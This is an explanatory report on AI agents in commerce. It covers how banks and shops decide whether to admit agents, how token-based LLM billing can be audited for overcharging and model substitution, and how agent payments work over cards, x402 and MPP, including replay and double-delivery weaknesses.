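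The formula above helps explain why banks are stricter than shops. If each agent visit saves a bank 10 cents and a hijacked agent could cost it 5,000 dollars, the bank saves money by admitting agents only if fewer than one visit in 50,000 ends in theft. RBC's policy covers online banking, so it does not by itself stop an agent from paying a shop with an RBC card.

### The user's right to send an agent and the site's right to refuse

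The case for the user is that the account is theirs, and that an agent does more of the work their browser may already do, such as filling in their address. If a site could ban any tool it disliked, it could ban those that skip its advertisements or compare its prices with a rival's. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quoted the Ninth Circuit panel as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the federal hacking law. That law carries criminal penalties, so a broad reading could affect far more than shopping.

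A site can object that the user's consent does not cover everyone who bears the risk. A shop may have to refund a purchase that an agent got wrong, and it pays for the extra traffic. Screenshots of a customer's account go to an AI company that the shop has no agreement with. A site that cannot tell an agent from its user also cannot give the agent fewer permissions than the user.

Both arguments are strong for banks. A user refused by one data seller can usually try another, but switching banks is a serious nuisance. However, a bank also has more to lose than a data seller. A limited token, such as one that lets an agent read balances but not move money, would address much of each side's concern. RBC's ban on direct access does not rule out such tokens.

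Signatures could resolve the complaint that agents disguise themselves, but they also make agents easier to block. If sites refuse every agent that identifies itself, agents will have a reason to pose as people. A seller that wants agents to sign has to offer them something in return, such as a higher request limit.

### Checks on customers and sanctions

In the United States, banks and firms that transmit money for others must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Most ordinary sellers have no general duty to identify buyers. Sanctions apply more broadly and forbid US persons and companies to deal with listed parties. A firm can face a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was dealing with.

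When a user pays by card, their bank has already identified them at account opening, and the seller's payment company has checked the seller. Visa wants to extend these checks to the agent. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* describes Visa's version of the "know your agent" check, which also covers the agent's payment credential and the limits of its authority. The database company could then rely on the card system for the buyer's identity.

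A stablecoin payment from a wallet the agent controls may have no such chain behind it. The seller or facilitator can check the wallet's address against lists of sanctioned addresses, but a sanctioned buyer can create a new address in seconds. Whether a US facilitator has the duties of a money transmitter depends largely on whether it controls the money. A US user may also be liable if the research agent pays a translator who turns out to be on a sanctions list, even though no person chose the translator. Agents that pick their own suppliers should therefore screen the payee before paying, as Circle does for sellers on its marketplace.

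### What common protocols would change

Several groups of companies are trying to agree on how agents should deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta and Sierra are developing an open standard with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were also working together on protocols that let agents communicate.

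A common protocol would mainly make it cheaper to admit agents. If ten assistants each used their own method, connecting them all to 1,000 shops would take up to 10,000 separate integrations. With a shared method, each assistant and shop would implement it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Small shops would gain most, since they can't afford to support every assistant separately. A shared method could also settle details such as the conflicting tags.

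Agreeing on a format would not settle which agents a site must admit or who keeps the registry. The eight companies in the Meta and Sierra project do not include Amazon or any of the banks that refuse agents, though an Amazon employee co-wrote the proposal for agents to describe themselves to websites.

Standards can also take longer than planned. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the IETF group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's document was still in its first version as a working-group draft. Meanwhile, OpenAI already signs requests from its browsing agent, Operator, while Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel check signatures for the websites they serve.

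## Measuring what was used

Once the database company decides to serve the research agent, it has to count the agent's queries before it can charge for them. The original plan assumed the queries would cost 8 dollars, the language model 4 and the translation 5. The agent can easily confirm the charge for the queries, but the charge for the language model depends on numbers that only the model provider sees.

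### What a meter has to do

Both sides need to agree on what counts as a billable unit. If the unit is one query, for example, they need to agree on whether a query that times out counts. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a billing protocol called TokenProv, in which the user's signed order states in advance which outcomes are billable. Under such a rule, the two sides in the earlier example would have agreed before the job began whether timeouts were billable, and therefore whether the 40 queries that timed out cost 16 cents or nothing.

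The meter also has to tie each unit to one buyer and one job. Zhang and colleagues describe a stable request identifier that the system creates when the agent finds a service and learns its terms. The payment, any retries and the final accounts can then refer to the same order, so the seller has no excuse for counting a retry as a new request.

Finally, the buyer needs a record it can check, and checking each item on a bill separately isn't enough. Suppose a reseller passes on two model calls, one costing 30 cents and the other 10, then bills the user for two copies of the first receipt and leaves out the second. Both items have genuine signatures and add up to the 60 cents billed, but the user owes 40. Du and colleagues' auditor catches this by requiring exactly one receipt for every call the provider accepted. The provider and the reseller both sign a record when a call passes between them,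 and either can send its copy directly to the auditor, so the auditor can still detect a call missing from the bill.

### What to charge for

Stripe sells billing software that lets companies charge for AI services per token, per request or per unit of computing, or combine a subscription with a charge for extra use. The choice of unit determines who pays when a job takes more work than expected.

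| Unit | Can the buyer count it? | Who pays for unexpected extra work | How the seller could take advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Yes | The seller, unless the buyer has to call again | Give thin answers, so that the buyer needs more calls |
| Token | Only for text it can see | The buyer | Produce more text than necessary, or overstate the count |
| Time | It can time the job, but can't see whether the machine was busy | The buyer | Work slowly |
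| Result | Yes, if both sides agree on what counts as a result | The seller | Pass off poor work as finished |

If the model has to process twice as much text as expected to write the market report, a buyer who pays per token owes 8 dollars instead of 4. A provider that charged a fixed 4 dollars for the report would bear the extra cost itself, so it would probably raise its price to cover such cases or cut the work short.

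Model providers mostly charge per token because their costs rise with the number of tokens. Charging this way is fair to the seller, but it makes the bill hard for the buyer to check.

### The seller holds the meter

The research agent can keep its own log of database queries and compare it with the company's. It can't do this with a language model, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the agent receives only the text and a usage figure. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as moral hazard, where one side can profit at the other's expense by doing something the other can't observe.

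Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges 10 dollars per million tokens, and a rival running the same model advertises 8 dollars but reports 25 percent more tokens. Both collect the same amount for the same answer, but the rival looks 20 percent cheaper and wins customers. Concern for reputation may deter some providers, but Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the market includes many small ones with less reputation to lose. Their experiments, like most research on token counts, simulate dishonest providers, while the evidence from real services concerns resellers.

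The 4-dollar model bill can illustrate what a buyer can check. Suppose it covers 20 calls to the model, and the provider charges 1 dollar per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input, the text the agent sends | 1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Visible output, the answers | 30,000 | $0.30 |
| Hidden output, the model's reasoning | 270,000 | $2.70 |
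| Total | 1,300,000 | $4.00 |

### Counting text the buyer can see

The input is the easiest part to recount, because the agent has the text. To count its tokens, the agent needs the provider's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or an official count. Anthropic offers a service that returns the number of input tokens before the agent sends the request, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use.

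In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 against official token counts. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Over the research agent's 20 calls, that would add between 8 cents and 1.20 dollars. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a reseller may add its own instructions to each request and may have disclosed this. At the six resellers where Wu and colleagues could see account balances, charges matched the reported tokens at list prices to the cent. At one of the six, the charges included the extra tokens, so an invoice can be calculated correctly and still be wrong.

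The bill's arithmetic is still worth checking. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) recomputes a reseller's bill from local token counts and published prices, including the lower price for cached input (text the provider has processed recently and can reuse). If 800,000 of the agent's million input tokens were cached at a tenth of the usual price, the input should cost 28 cents. A reseller that ignored the discount would charge a dollar.

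Visible output is harder to recount than input because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

A provider could publish how likely the model was to choose each token, which would make an odd split stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the plausible split with the most tokens is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. In their tests on a small Llama model, a provider using a simple method could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent while keeping the split plausible. The maximum fell to 1.8 percent and then 0.28 percent when the model had to choose from narrower sets of likely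 tokens. The method worked only at high randomness settings, like those people use for creative writing. In the example, 11.2 percent of the visible output is worth about 3 cents.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a provider overcharges by reporting more tokens than its model used. An auditor with access to the model estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer, and subtracts this from the reported count. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor multiplies it by 1 + λE, where E is the difference and λ is a small number that sets the test's sensitivity. If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero and the score does not tend to rise. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which happens to an honest provider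 at most 5 percent of the time.

For the Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider adds three tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 21 percent with each answer and passes 20 after 16 answers, ignoring random variation. With one extra token, it passes 20 after 45 answers. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, and it flagged no honest provider in 150 audits of each of three small models. The main obstacle is that the test requires access to the model, which providers of closed models don't give to buyers. The auditor can also use answers that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit starts.

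Another approach is to remove the provider's motive to misreport tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that when a bill is the sum of a price for each token, this motive disappears only if the price depends on the characters in the text. If tokens average four characters, a price of 10 dollars per million tokens becomes 2.50 dollars per million characters, which anyone can count. The provider would earn about the same overall but lose money on some answers, particularly in languages where each token covers few characters. A provider that had a 20 percent margin before the change would still profit on 92.4 percent of the Llama model's answers. The provider could still raise its bills by making the model wordier, and the buyer can't count the characters in reasoning it never sees.

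### Reasoning the buyer can't see

Many models write long reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide most of it, partly so that competitors can't train models on it, but they charge for it as output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage records include the number of reasoning tokens in each call, but the buyer can't check the count. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of agents that overspent, puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible text. In the example, the hidden text is nine times as long and makes up two thirds of the bill.

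Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way to audit this text without publishing it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes a numerical fingerprint of each token and block, using software that the auditor chose. It then hashes the token fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Sending this final hash to the auditor commits the provider to the whole set. A user who suspects overcharging picks random tokens for the auditor to check. For each one, the provider must supply the fingerprint and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. With 13,500 hidden tokens, the average for one call in the example, this takes 14 hashes per token checked.

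The hashes show that the provider committed to 13,500 fingerprints, but some of those could be junk. CoIn therefore uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In tests on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, it caught an average of up to 94.7 percent of cases where the provider added three false tokens for every real one. When the false tokens amounted to 10 percent, it caught about 40 percent.

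Auditing all 20 calls would raise the chance of catching a cheat, but also of accusing an honest provider. If the audit wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest calls, an honest provider would have a 64 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once. Honest reasoning can look irrelevant because models explore dead ends, and the network that compares reasoning blocks with answers misjudged about 12 percent of genuine blocks. A provider that CoIn flags may have to show the user its reasoning to clear itself.

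*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the length of the hidden text from the question and the answer. This requires less from the provider, but the same question and answer can follow from short or long reasoning, so the estimate can expose only large overstatements. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method along with CoIn and the statistical test of visible output, and found that a dishonest provider can pass audits that rely on evidence it supplies.

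### A cheaper model under the same name

A bill can be wrong even when the token count is right, if the tokens came from a different model than the one the customer is charged for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. A provider might serve a smaller model, or a compressed version that needs less memory, and charge for the original. It might do this for only some requests, or recognise test questions and answer those with the original.

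In the example, each call costs 20 cents. If the provider serves two of the 20 calls with a model that should cost a tenth as much, the user overpays by 36 cents, even though every token count is correct.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used a technique called fingerprinting, which sends each service chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 services, 11 appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the technique wrongly flagged correctly labeled services 3 percent of the time, so it would produce fewer than one false alarm on average in 24 tests. GPT-5 as sold by two of the resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a small free model, and one of the two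 charged OpenAI's full price.

Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee the full service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it scored about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent when accessed directly through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money.

It is unclear whether more expensive resellers are more honest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy. Wu and colleagues found unusual answers at seven of ten cheap resellers and two of ten others, a difference that would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Both samples are small, and neither group chose its resellers at random.

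A reseller that substitutes another model on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the reseller's answers would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, such as more or less randomness, which shift all the answers together. The test corrects for this shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising. In 13 of 16 trials, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a provider that substituted one answer in ten, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. In one trial, it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model.

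The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the test works for open models but not for closed ones like GPT-6 Astra. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the text of the answers and can estimate the share of traffic sent to a substitute model if that model is already known. The paper also cites work in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Buyers can check a reseller against the official service, but they have no similar reference for checking the official service itself.

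### Finding an extra 80 cents

Suppose the model provider overstates its tokens by 20 percent, so the bill is $4.80 instead of $4. The whole job then costs $17.80, which does not exceed the user's limit of $20. Checking the bill against list prices doesn't reveal the overcharge either, because the reported tokens multiplied by those prices come to $4.80. Whether any other check can detect it depends on where the provider put the extra tokens.

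| Where the extra 80 cents goes | Overstatement there | Recount by the buyer | Statistical test of visible output | Audit of hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 20% | Finds 26 cents and misses 54 | Likely to flag it | May flag it |
| All in the input | 80% | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| All in the visible output | 267% | Finds it | Flags it quickly | Misses it |
| All in the hidden reasoning | 30% | Misses it | Misses it | May flag it, but a provider can cheat the audit |

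A dishonest provider would choose the last row. The buyer could give the same job to a second provider and compare, but another model may need more or less reasoning, and even the same model's reasoning varies in length from run to run, so a 30 percent difference on one job would prove little.

### What the remedies cost and prove

Signed usage records are the improvement that adds the least overhead. In Du and colleagues' tests on five models, the signed version of TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, or a little over a second for the agent's 20 calls. The records show which calls took place and who ordered them, and they prevent the seller from later changing its account of what was used. They don't guarantee that the count is correct, because the seller can sign a wrong number.

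Trusted hardware makes it harder for a provider to sign a wrong usage count. A sealed part of the processor runs a program that even the machine's owner can't alter. An auditor sends a new random number, and the hardware returns it with a signed hash of the program it is running. If the hash matches a program the auditor has approved, the auditor can rely on the counts the program signs. The provider has to run its models on such hardware, and everyone has to trust the company that made the chip.

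A provider can prove inference (running a model to get an answer) cryptographically, without the special hardware. The provider first commits to a particular model, then proves mathematically that this model generated the answer from the given input with the reported number of tokens. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the model or its reasoning. Generating these proofs takes a lot of computing, so designers try to avoid doing it during every call. TokenProv lets the provider commit to the data at the time of the call and create the proof only if somebody asks for an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the protocol's delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

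*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks only a small share of requests, which slowed the system by less than 1 percent. The method can expose substituted models as well as false token counts. Sampling works better over more calls. If a provider cheats on one call in ten and auditors check one in a hundred, each call has one chance in 1,000 of exposing the cheating. That gives a 95 percent chance of catching the provider after 3,000 calls, but only 2 percent after the research agent's 20 calls. Sampling therefore protects buyers best if they pool their results and the provider can't tell in advance which calls auditors will check.

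| Remedy | Cost | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage records | About 60 milliseconds per request in TokenProv | Which calls took place, and that each appears once on the bill | Whether the signed counts are true |
| Recount by the buyer | Very little, but the buyer needs the tokenizer | The input count, and roughly the visible output count | Hidden reasoning, and which model ran |
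| Statistical audit | Dozens to hundreds of answers, and usually access to the model | That a provider is probably cheating overall | Which particular bill is wrong |
| Trusted hardware | The provider must use it for its models | That an approved program ran the model and counted | Whether the chip maker deserves trust |
| Cryptographic proof | Heavy computing for each proof | That the committed model produced this answer with this count | Any call that nobody checks |

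Even a perfect proof shows only that the model did the work, some of which may have been unnecessary. For small purchases like this one, a sensible buyer would recount what it can see, keep signed records and buy from the official provider where possible. Hardware and proofs make more sense for a company that spends heavily, or for a marketplace that can require them from every seller.

### Costs when agents hire agents

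The translation costs 5 dollars whatever the translator spends, so the translator's operator has to track those costs itself. Accounting is harder if the research agent starts several agents and pays for everything they use. Suppose one agent searches, another drafts the report and a third checks it, and together they spend the 4 dollars on the model. Anthropic reports costs by API key and by workspace, according to *Beyond Training*. If the three agents share a key, as agents in many organisations do, that report can't show what each one spent. Separate keys would show this, but if the drafting agent also works for other users, its key wouldn't show how much it spent on each job.

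The agents can solve this by passing a job identifier down the chain. The research agent creates one for the whole report, and each agent it starts adds its own identifier to every request. In TokenProv, each call gets a new identifier, and each record includes a hash of the user's signed order. A retry also carries the identifier of the group it belongs to. The user can then add up the costs by job or by agent and see how much was spent on failed attempts. Sellers who shared their records could use a common job identifier to learn what else the agent bought. To prevent this, the agent can give each seller a different code and keep the list that links the codes to the job.

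Each agent also needs its own budget, taken out of the research agent's. Without such limits, one agent that gets stuck can spend the whole budget. *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

Loops are expensive because a model usually doesn't remember earlier calls, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time. In the example, the first call sends 2,500 tokens and each later call sends 5,000 more than the one before, so n calls send 2,500n² tokens. This gives the million input tokens for 20 calls. If the agent gets stuck and makes 100 calls, it sends 25 million input tokens, which cost $25, and the output costs another $15. Making five times as many calls therefore costs ten times as much, though a discount for cached text would reduce the difference.

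Retries multiply in a similar way. If the agent, a reseller and the provider's software each try a failing request up to three times, one request can turn into 27.

An agent that tracks its own spending may still go over budget, because it doesn't know what a call will cost until the model has finished reasoning. The safe approach is to reserve enough money for the worst case before each call. For calls with a lot of reasoning, *Token Budgets* reports reservations of 12 to 40 times the amount needed, which would be $2.40 to $8 for a 20-cent call. An agent with $4 to spend on the model could run only one such call at a time at the lower figure and none at the higher. Limiting the reasoning in each call makes the reservation smaller.

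The total can also be too low. If an agent closes the connection partway through an answer, the provider's final usage message may never arrive. The agent's log then records less than the provider will charge. The agent should count the full reservation as spent until it can check the provider's cost report.

A limit on the number of calls avoids some of these problems, because the agent can count its calls before it knows any prices. The user's order in TokenProv can limit attempts and retries as well as tokens and money. The auditor checks these limits only afterwards, so the agent's software has to enforce them before each call. In the example, a limit of 30 calls would cap the model bill at 6.75 dollars, as long as each call used a normal amount of text.

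## Paying for one purchase

The research agent and the database company have agreed on 8 dollars for 2,000 queries. The agent could put the amount on an account that the user pays later, charge a card, order a bank transfer or send a stablecoin.

| Method | Who checks the payer | When the seller can count on the money | Whether the payer can get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account billed later | The seller, when the user opens the account | When the user pays the invoice | The user can refuse to pay for charges they dispute |
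| Card | The bank that issued the card | The bank approves at once and pays days later, but a dispute can undo the payment for months | Yes, through the bank or a refund from the seller |
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | Within seconds in instant systems such as FedNow in the United States; a day or more in slower ones | Rarely, once an instant transfer has gone through |
| Stablecoin transfer | Usually a facilitator, and then the blockchain network | Usually within seconds | Only if the seller sends it back |

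An account only postpones the choice of how to pay, since the user still has to pay the invoice. A bank transfer requires access to the user's bank account, which RBC, BMO and other banks now refuse to agents. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo published in March 2026, is meant to cover every payment method. Its *What is MPP?* page mentions bank transfers, but its *Frequently asked questions* page lists only stablecoins, cards and Lightning (a network for Bitcoin payments) as in production.

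Someone buying from a stranger mostly has to choose between cards and stablecoins. A dishonest buyer can use the queries they bought and then dispute the card charge, while a dishonest seller can keep a stablecoin payment and deliver nothing.

### What the fees allow

Online card payments in the US commonly cost the seller 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. At that price, the seller pays 53 cents in fees on a single 8-dollar charge for 2,000 queries. Charging for each query separately would raise the fees to about 600 dollars, because the seller would pay the 30 cents 2,000 times.

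Stablecoin fees are much lower. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, measured x402 payments in the last quarter of 2025. On Base, a low-fee blockchain that Coinbase started, 91.5 million successful payments cost about $145,400 in network fees, or about 0.16 cents each. The facilitator pays this fee, and some facilitators pass it on to sellers.

| How the agent pays for 2,000 queries | Payments | Fees |
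|---|---|---|
| Card, one query at a time | 2,000 | $600.23 |
| Card, 50 cents at a time | 16 | $5.03 |
| Card, all at once | 1 | $0.53 |
| Stablecoin on Base, one query at a time | 2,000 | About $3.18 |
| Stablecoin on Base, all at once | 1 | About 0.2 cents |

One query costs 0.4 cents, and if each query were paid for separately, fees would take 40 percent of that even on Base. Stripe would not accept such small payments, since its minimum is 50 cents for an agent's card payment and 1 cent for a stablecoin payment, according to its *Machine payments*. MPP also has sessions, which add up many small charges before settling.

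Card fees also add up when an agent buys from several sellers. If the database company, the model provider and the translator each charged a card, they would pay $1.39 in fees on $17 of sales. One charge of $17 would cost $0.79, so a hub that collected the money once could save $0.60.

### A card token for one purchase

To avoid giving the agent the user's card number, payment companies issue a card token, a limited stand-in like the payment token in AP2.

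The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, lets an AI agent's platform pay a seller with a restricted token. The platform opens an order with the seller, which sends back a list of the goods and the total price. Once the user confirms, the platform asks a payment company for a token that works only for that seller, up to that total and for a limited time. The platform sends the token to the seller, which charges it through its own payment company and remains responsible for delivery and refunds. Stripe calls its version a Shared Payment Token.

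If somebody steals a token that is valid only for 8 dollars at the database company, they cannot spend it at another shop. The database company can still charge the 8 dollars and deliver poor data, but the user can then dispute the charge.

Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a stand-in, which Mastercard exchanges for the real number when it asks the cardholder's bank to approve the purchase. The seller never handles the real number, and the bank can still decline. Mastercard later added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user allowed, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes as an extension of Agent Pay.

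Some of these products are already in use. Stripe offers Shared Payment Tokens to businesses in every US state and in some other countries. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July 2026, and that shopping is the most common use of Meta's Muse assistant. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said that the company's new partnership with OpenAI includes Agent Pay (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

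### EMVCo's draft for keeping track of consent

A token for one purchase cannot show whether the user has already spent too much elsewhere. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of someone who lets an agent spend up to 300 dollars a month on groceries. A fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is still valid.

EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, released a draft framework for such cases on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. EMVCo (2026) proposes Intent Services, shared systems in which companies involved in a payment could register what the user authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. The draft describes the parties' roles and the data they would exchange, but it is a basis for later specifications, so developers cannot yet build a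 compatible service from it.

AP2 does not make anyone responsible for keeping the running total, but an Intent Service could do it. Like a wallet, it would have to reserve the money as it checks the total, and it would count only the purchases that companies report to it.

EMVCo may later add a way to identify the agent and a marker showing the bank that an agent was involved. With the marker, a bank could apply different standards to agents than to people when checking for fraud.

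### An x402 payment, message by message

The x402 protocol is named after code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved but hardly anyone used. If the database company sells the query pack through x402, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The agent requests the pack as it would request any web page.
2. The company replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price of 8 USDC, the blockchain, the company's wallet address and a time limit.
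3. The agent compares the terms with its budget and signs an authorisation to move exactly 8 USDC from its wallet to the company's. The authorisation has a start time, an end time and a nonce. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The company sends the authorisation and its own terms to a facilitator, which checks the signature, amount, recipient, expiry and balance. No money has moved yet.
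5. The company prepares the pack.
6. The company asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and reports the result.
7. The company delivers the pack with a confirmation of the payment.

The agent needs no account with the company and no currency for network fees. The company can do the facilitator's work itself. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the buyer's money.

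The facilitator's check in step 4 resembles a card authorisation but gives the seller much less protection. When a bank approves a card payment, it normally holds the amount for the seller. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody guarantees an x402 payment between the check and the settlement. The agent could spend the 8 USDC elsewhere while the company prepares the pack, and the settlement would then fail.

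A seller could settle first, but the payment is irreversible, so the buyer would lose its money if the seller's work then failed. Preparing a query pack costs almost nothing, so the database company can prepare it, settle and then deliver. A seller whose work is expensive has to either work first and risk its own costs, or settle first and risk the buyer's money.

### The same purchase over MPP

An MPP purchase begins the same way, with the agent requesting the pack and the company returning code 402 and what MPP calls a challenge. The Machine Payments Protocol's *Stripe* page describes the remaining steps for a card payment.

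1. The challenge states the amount, the currency, the seller's Stripe profile and the kinds of payment it accepts.
2. The agent's software asks Stripe for a Shared Payment Token with limits that match the challenge.
3. The agent repeats its request with a credential that contains the token.
4. The company uses the token to charge the card through Stripe.
5. The company delivers the pack with a receipt that refers to the charge.

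Stripe and the bank check the payment here, and no facilitator or blockchain takes part. The company collects payment before it delivers, but the user can still dispute the charge.

An agent with stablecoins can use MPP too. In Stripe's *MPP* guide, the agent pays into the seller's address on the Tempo blockchain, and Stripe converts the money and adds it to the seller's ordinary balance. Stripe can also pay the network fee. The exchange is much the same for the agent as with x402, but the seller deals with a payment company it may already use.

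MPP's main technical difference from x402 is how it protects the terms. Each challenge has an identifier that the server computes with a secret key, so if an agent lowers the price in its copy, the identifier no longer matches. MPP can also tie a payment to the content of the request. An attacker who steals the secret key could forge challenges, so the seller has to guard it carefully.

Sellers using x402 can now delay settlement and settle payments in batches, according to Coinbase's documentation. MPP's developers also contrast it with x402 by stating that x402 needs a blockchain transaction for every request, which is out of date. MPP buyers can pay existing x402 services, according to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* page, and one MPP software kit lets a seller accept both protocols at the same address.

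### When the agent does not know whether it has paid

If the connection drops after the agent sends its signed authorisation, the company may never have received it, may still be settling it, or may have collected the 8 dollars and sent a reply that got lost.

To retry a payment, the agent should resend the same authorisation. The blockchain accepts each nonce only once, so resending the authorisation cannot take another 8 dollars. If the agent signs a new one with a new nonce, it may pay twice. Its software should therefore save each authorisation before sending it, so that the agent can resend the same one after a restart.

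The company has to recognise the repeated request and send the pack again. If it only asks the facilitator to settle, the facilitator will report that the nonce has already been used, and the company will refuse an agent that has paid.

If the company stops answering, the agent can check on the blockchain whether the nonce has been used. If it has, the payment went through. If it hasn't and the authorisation has expired, the agent can safely sign a new one. In Wang and colleagues' sample, an authorisation lasts 106 seconds, so the agent would wait less than two minutes.

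A slow blockchain can cause the same confusion. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* describes facilitators that stop waiting and report failure while the payment is still pending. If the payment then goes through, the seller has the money but no record of it, and refuses to deliver. A seller should treat a timeout as an unknown result and check the blockchain before asking for payment again.

Wang and colleagues found that 1.99 percent of x402 settlement attempts on Base failed, compared with 0.018 percent on Solana, another blockchain. In more than half of the failures on Base, somebody had already used or cancelled the authorisation. Only 57 senders accounted for over a million of these failures, which could have come from replay attacks or badly written retry software. The blockchain records do not show which.

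Payment companies usually let the seller attach an idempotency key to a card charge, a label that stays the same when the seller repeats the request. If the first charge went through, the payment company returns its result instead of charging again. According to the MPP documentation, the service deducts no money for failed requests, but that cannot cover a lost reply. The server charges the card before it sends the pack, so a user whose pack never arrives has still paid and may need a refund.

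### One payment, many deliveries

A dishonest buyer can exploit retries by sending the same authorisation many times at once. Every copy may pass the facilitator's check before the first one settles. The blockchain then transfers the money only once, but the seller may already have answered every request.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent 1,000 copies of one payment to a live service on a test version of Base. In the worst round, the service answered 248 of them but collected only one payment of 0.1 cents. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports a smaller attack with real money on Base, using Coinbase's facilitator. Of 50 rounds with 20 simultaneous copies each, three produced a second delivery and none produced a third.

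The number of extra deliveries probably depends heavily on the seller's software and on how many copies arrive together, so neither result is a general rate. The damage depends on what the seller sells. Two hundred copies of the same query pack are worth little more than one if they all draw on the same 2,000 queries, but a model provider that answers 248 requests has to do the work for each one.

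A seller can prevent this by recording each payment in one indivisible step before delivering, and refusing any other request that uses the same payment. All of the seller's servers have to share this record, because servers with separate records could each accept the payment once. Settling before delivery also works. Li and colleagues tested a software kit with 50 copies of one payment, which resulted in one delivery when the kit settled first and 50 when it settled in the background.

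Some kits have had the wrong default. Wang and colleagues found that an official Coinbase kit for Flask, a Python web framework, delivered the purchase as soon as the check succeeded, whether or not settlement followed. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that the Flask kit also collected no payment when the seller redirected the buyer to a file stored elsewhere. The eight other official kits in that comparison did not have this second error.

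Even a settled payment can disappear if the blockchain replaces its most recent blocks. Li and colleagues simulated a seller who delivers immediately, with each new payment having a 5 percent chance of disappearing this way, and about 5 percent of deliveries went unpaid. That result mostly follows from the assumed 5 percent chance, and the simulation did not measure how often real payments on Base disappear.

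One recommendation is to wait for at least 3 blocks for purchases under 1 dollar and at least 12 for those over 10 dollars. With a block every two seconds, that means at least 6 or 24 seconds. A wait of that length is tolerable for a single 8-dollar purchase, but if the agent instead bought 2,000 queries one after another and waited 6 seconds for each, it would need more than three hours.

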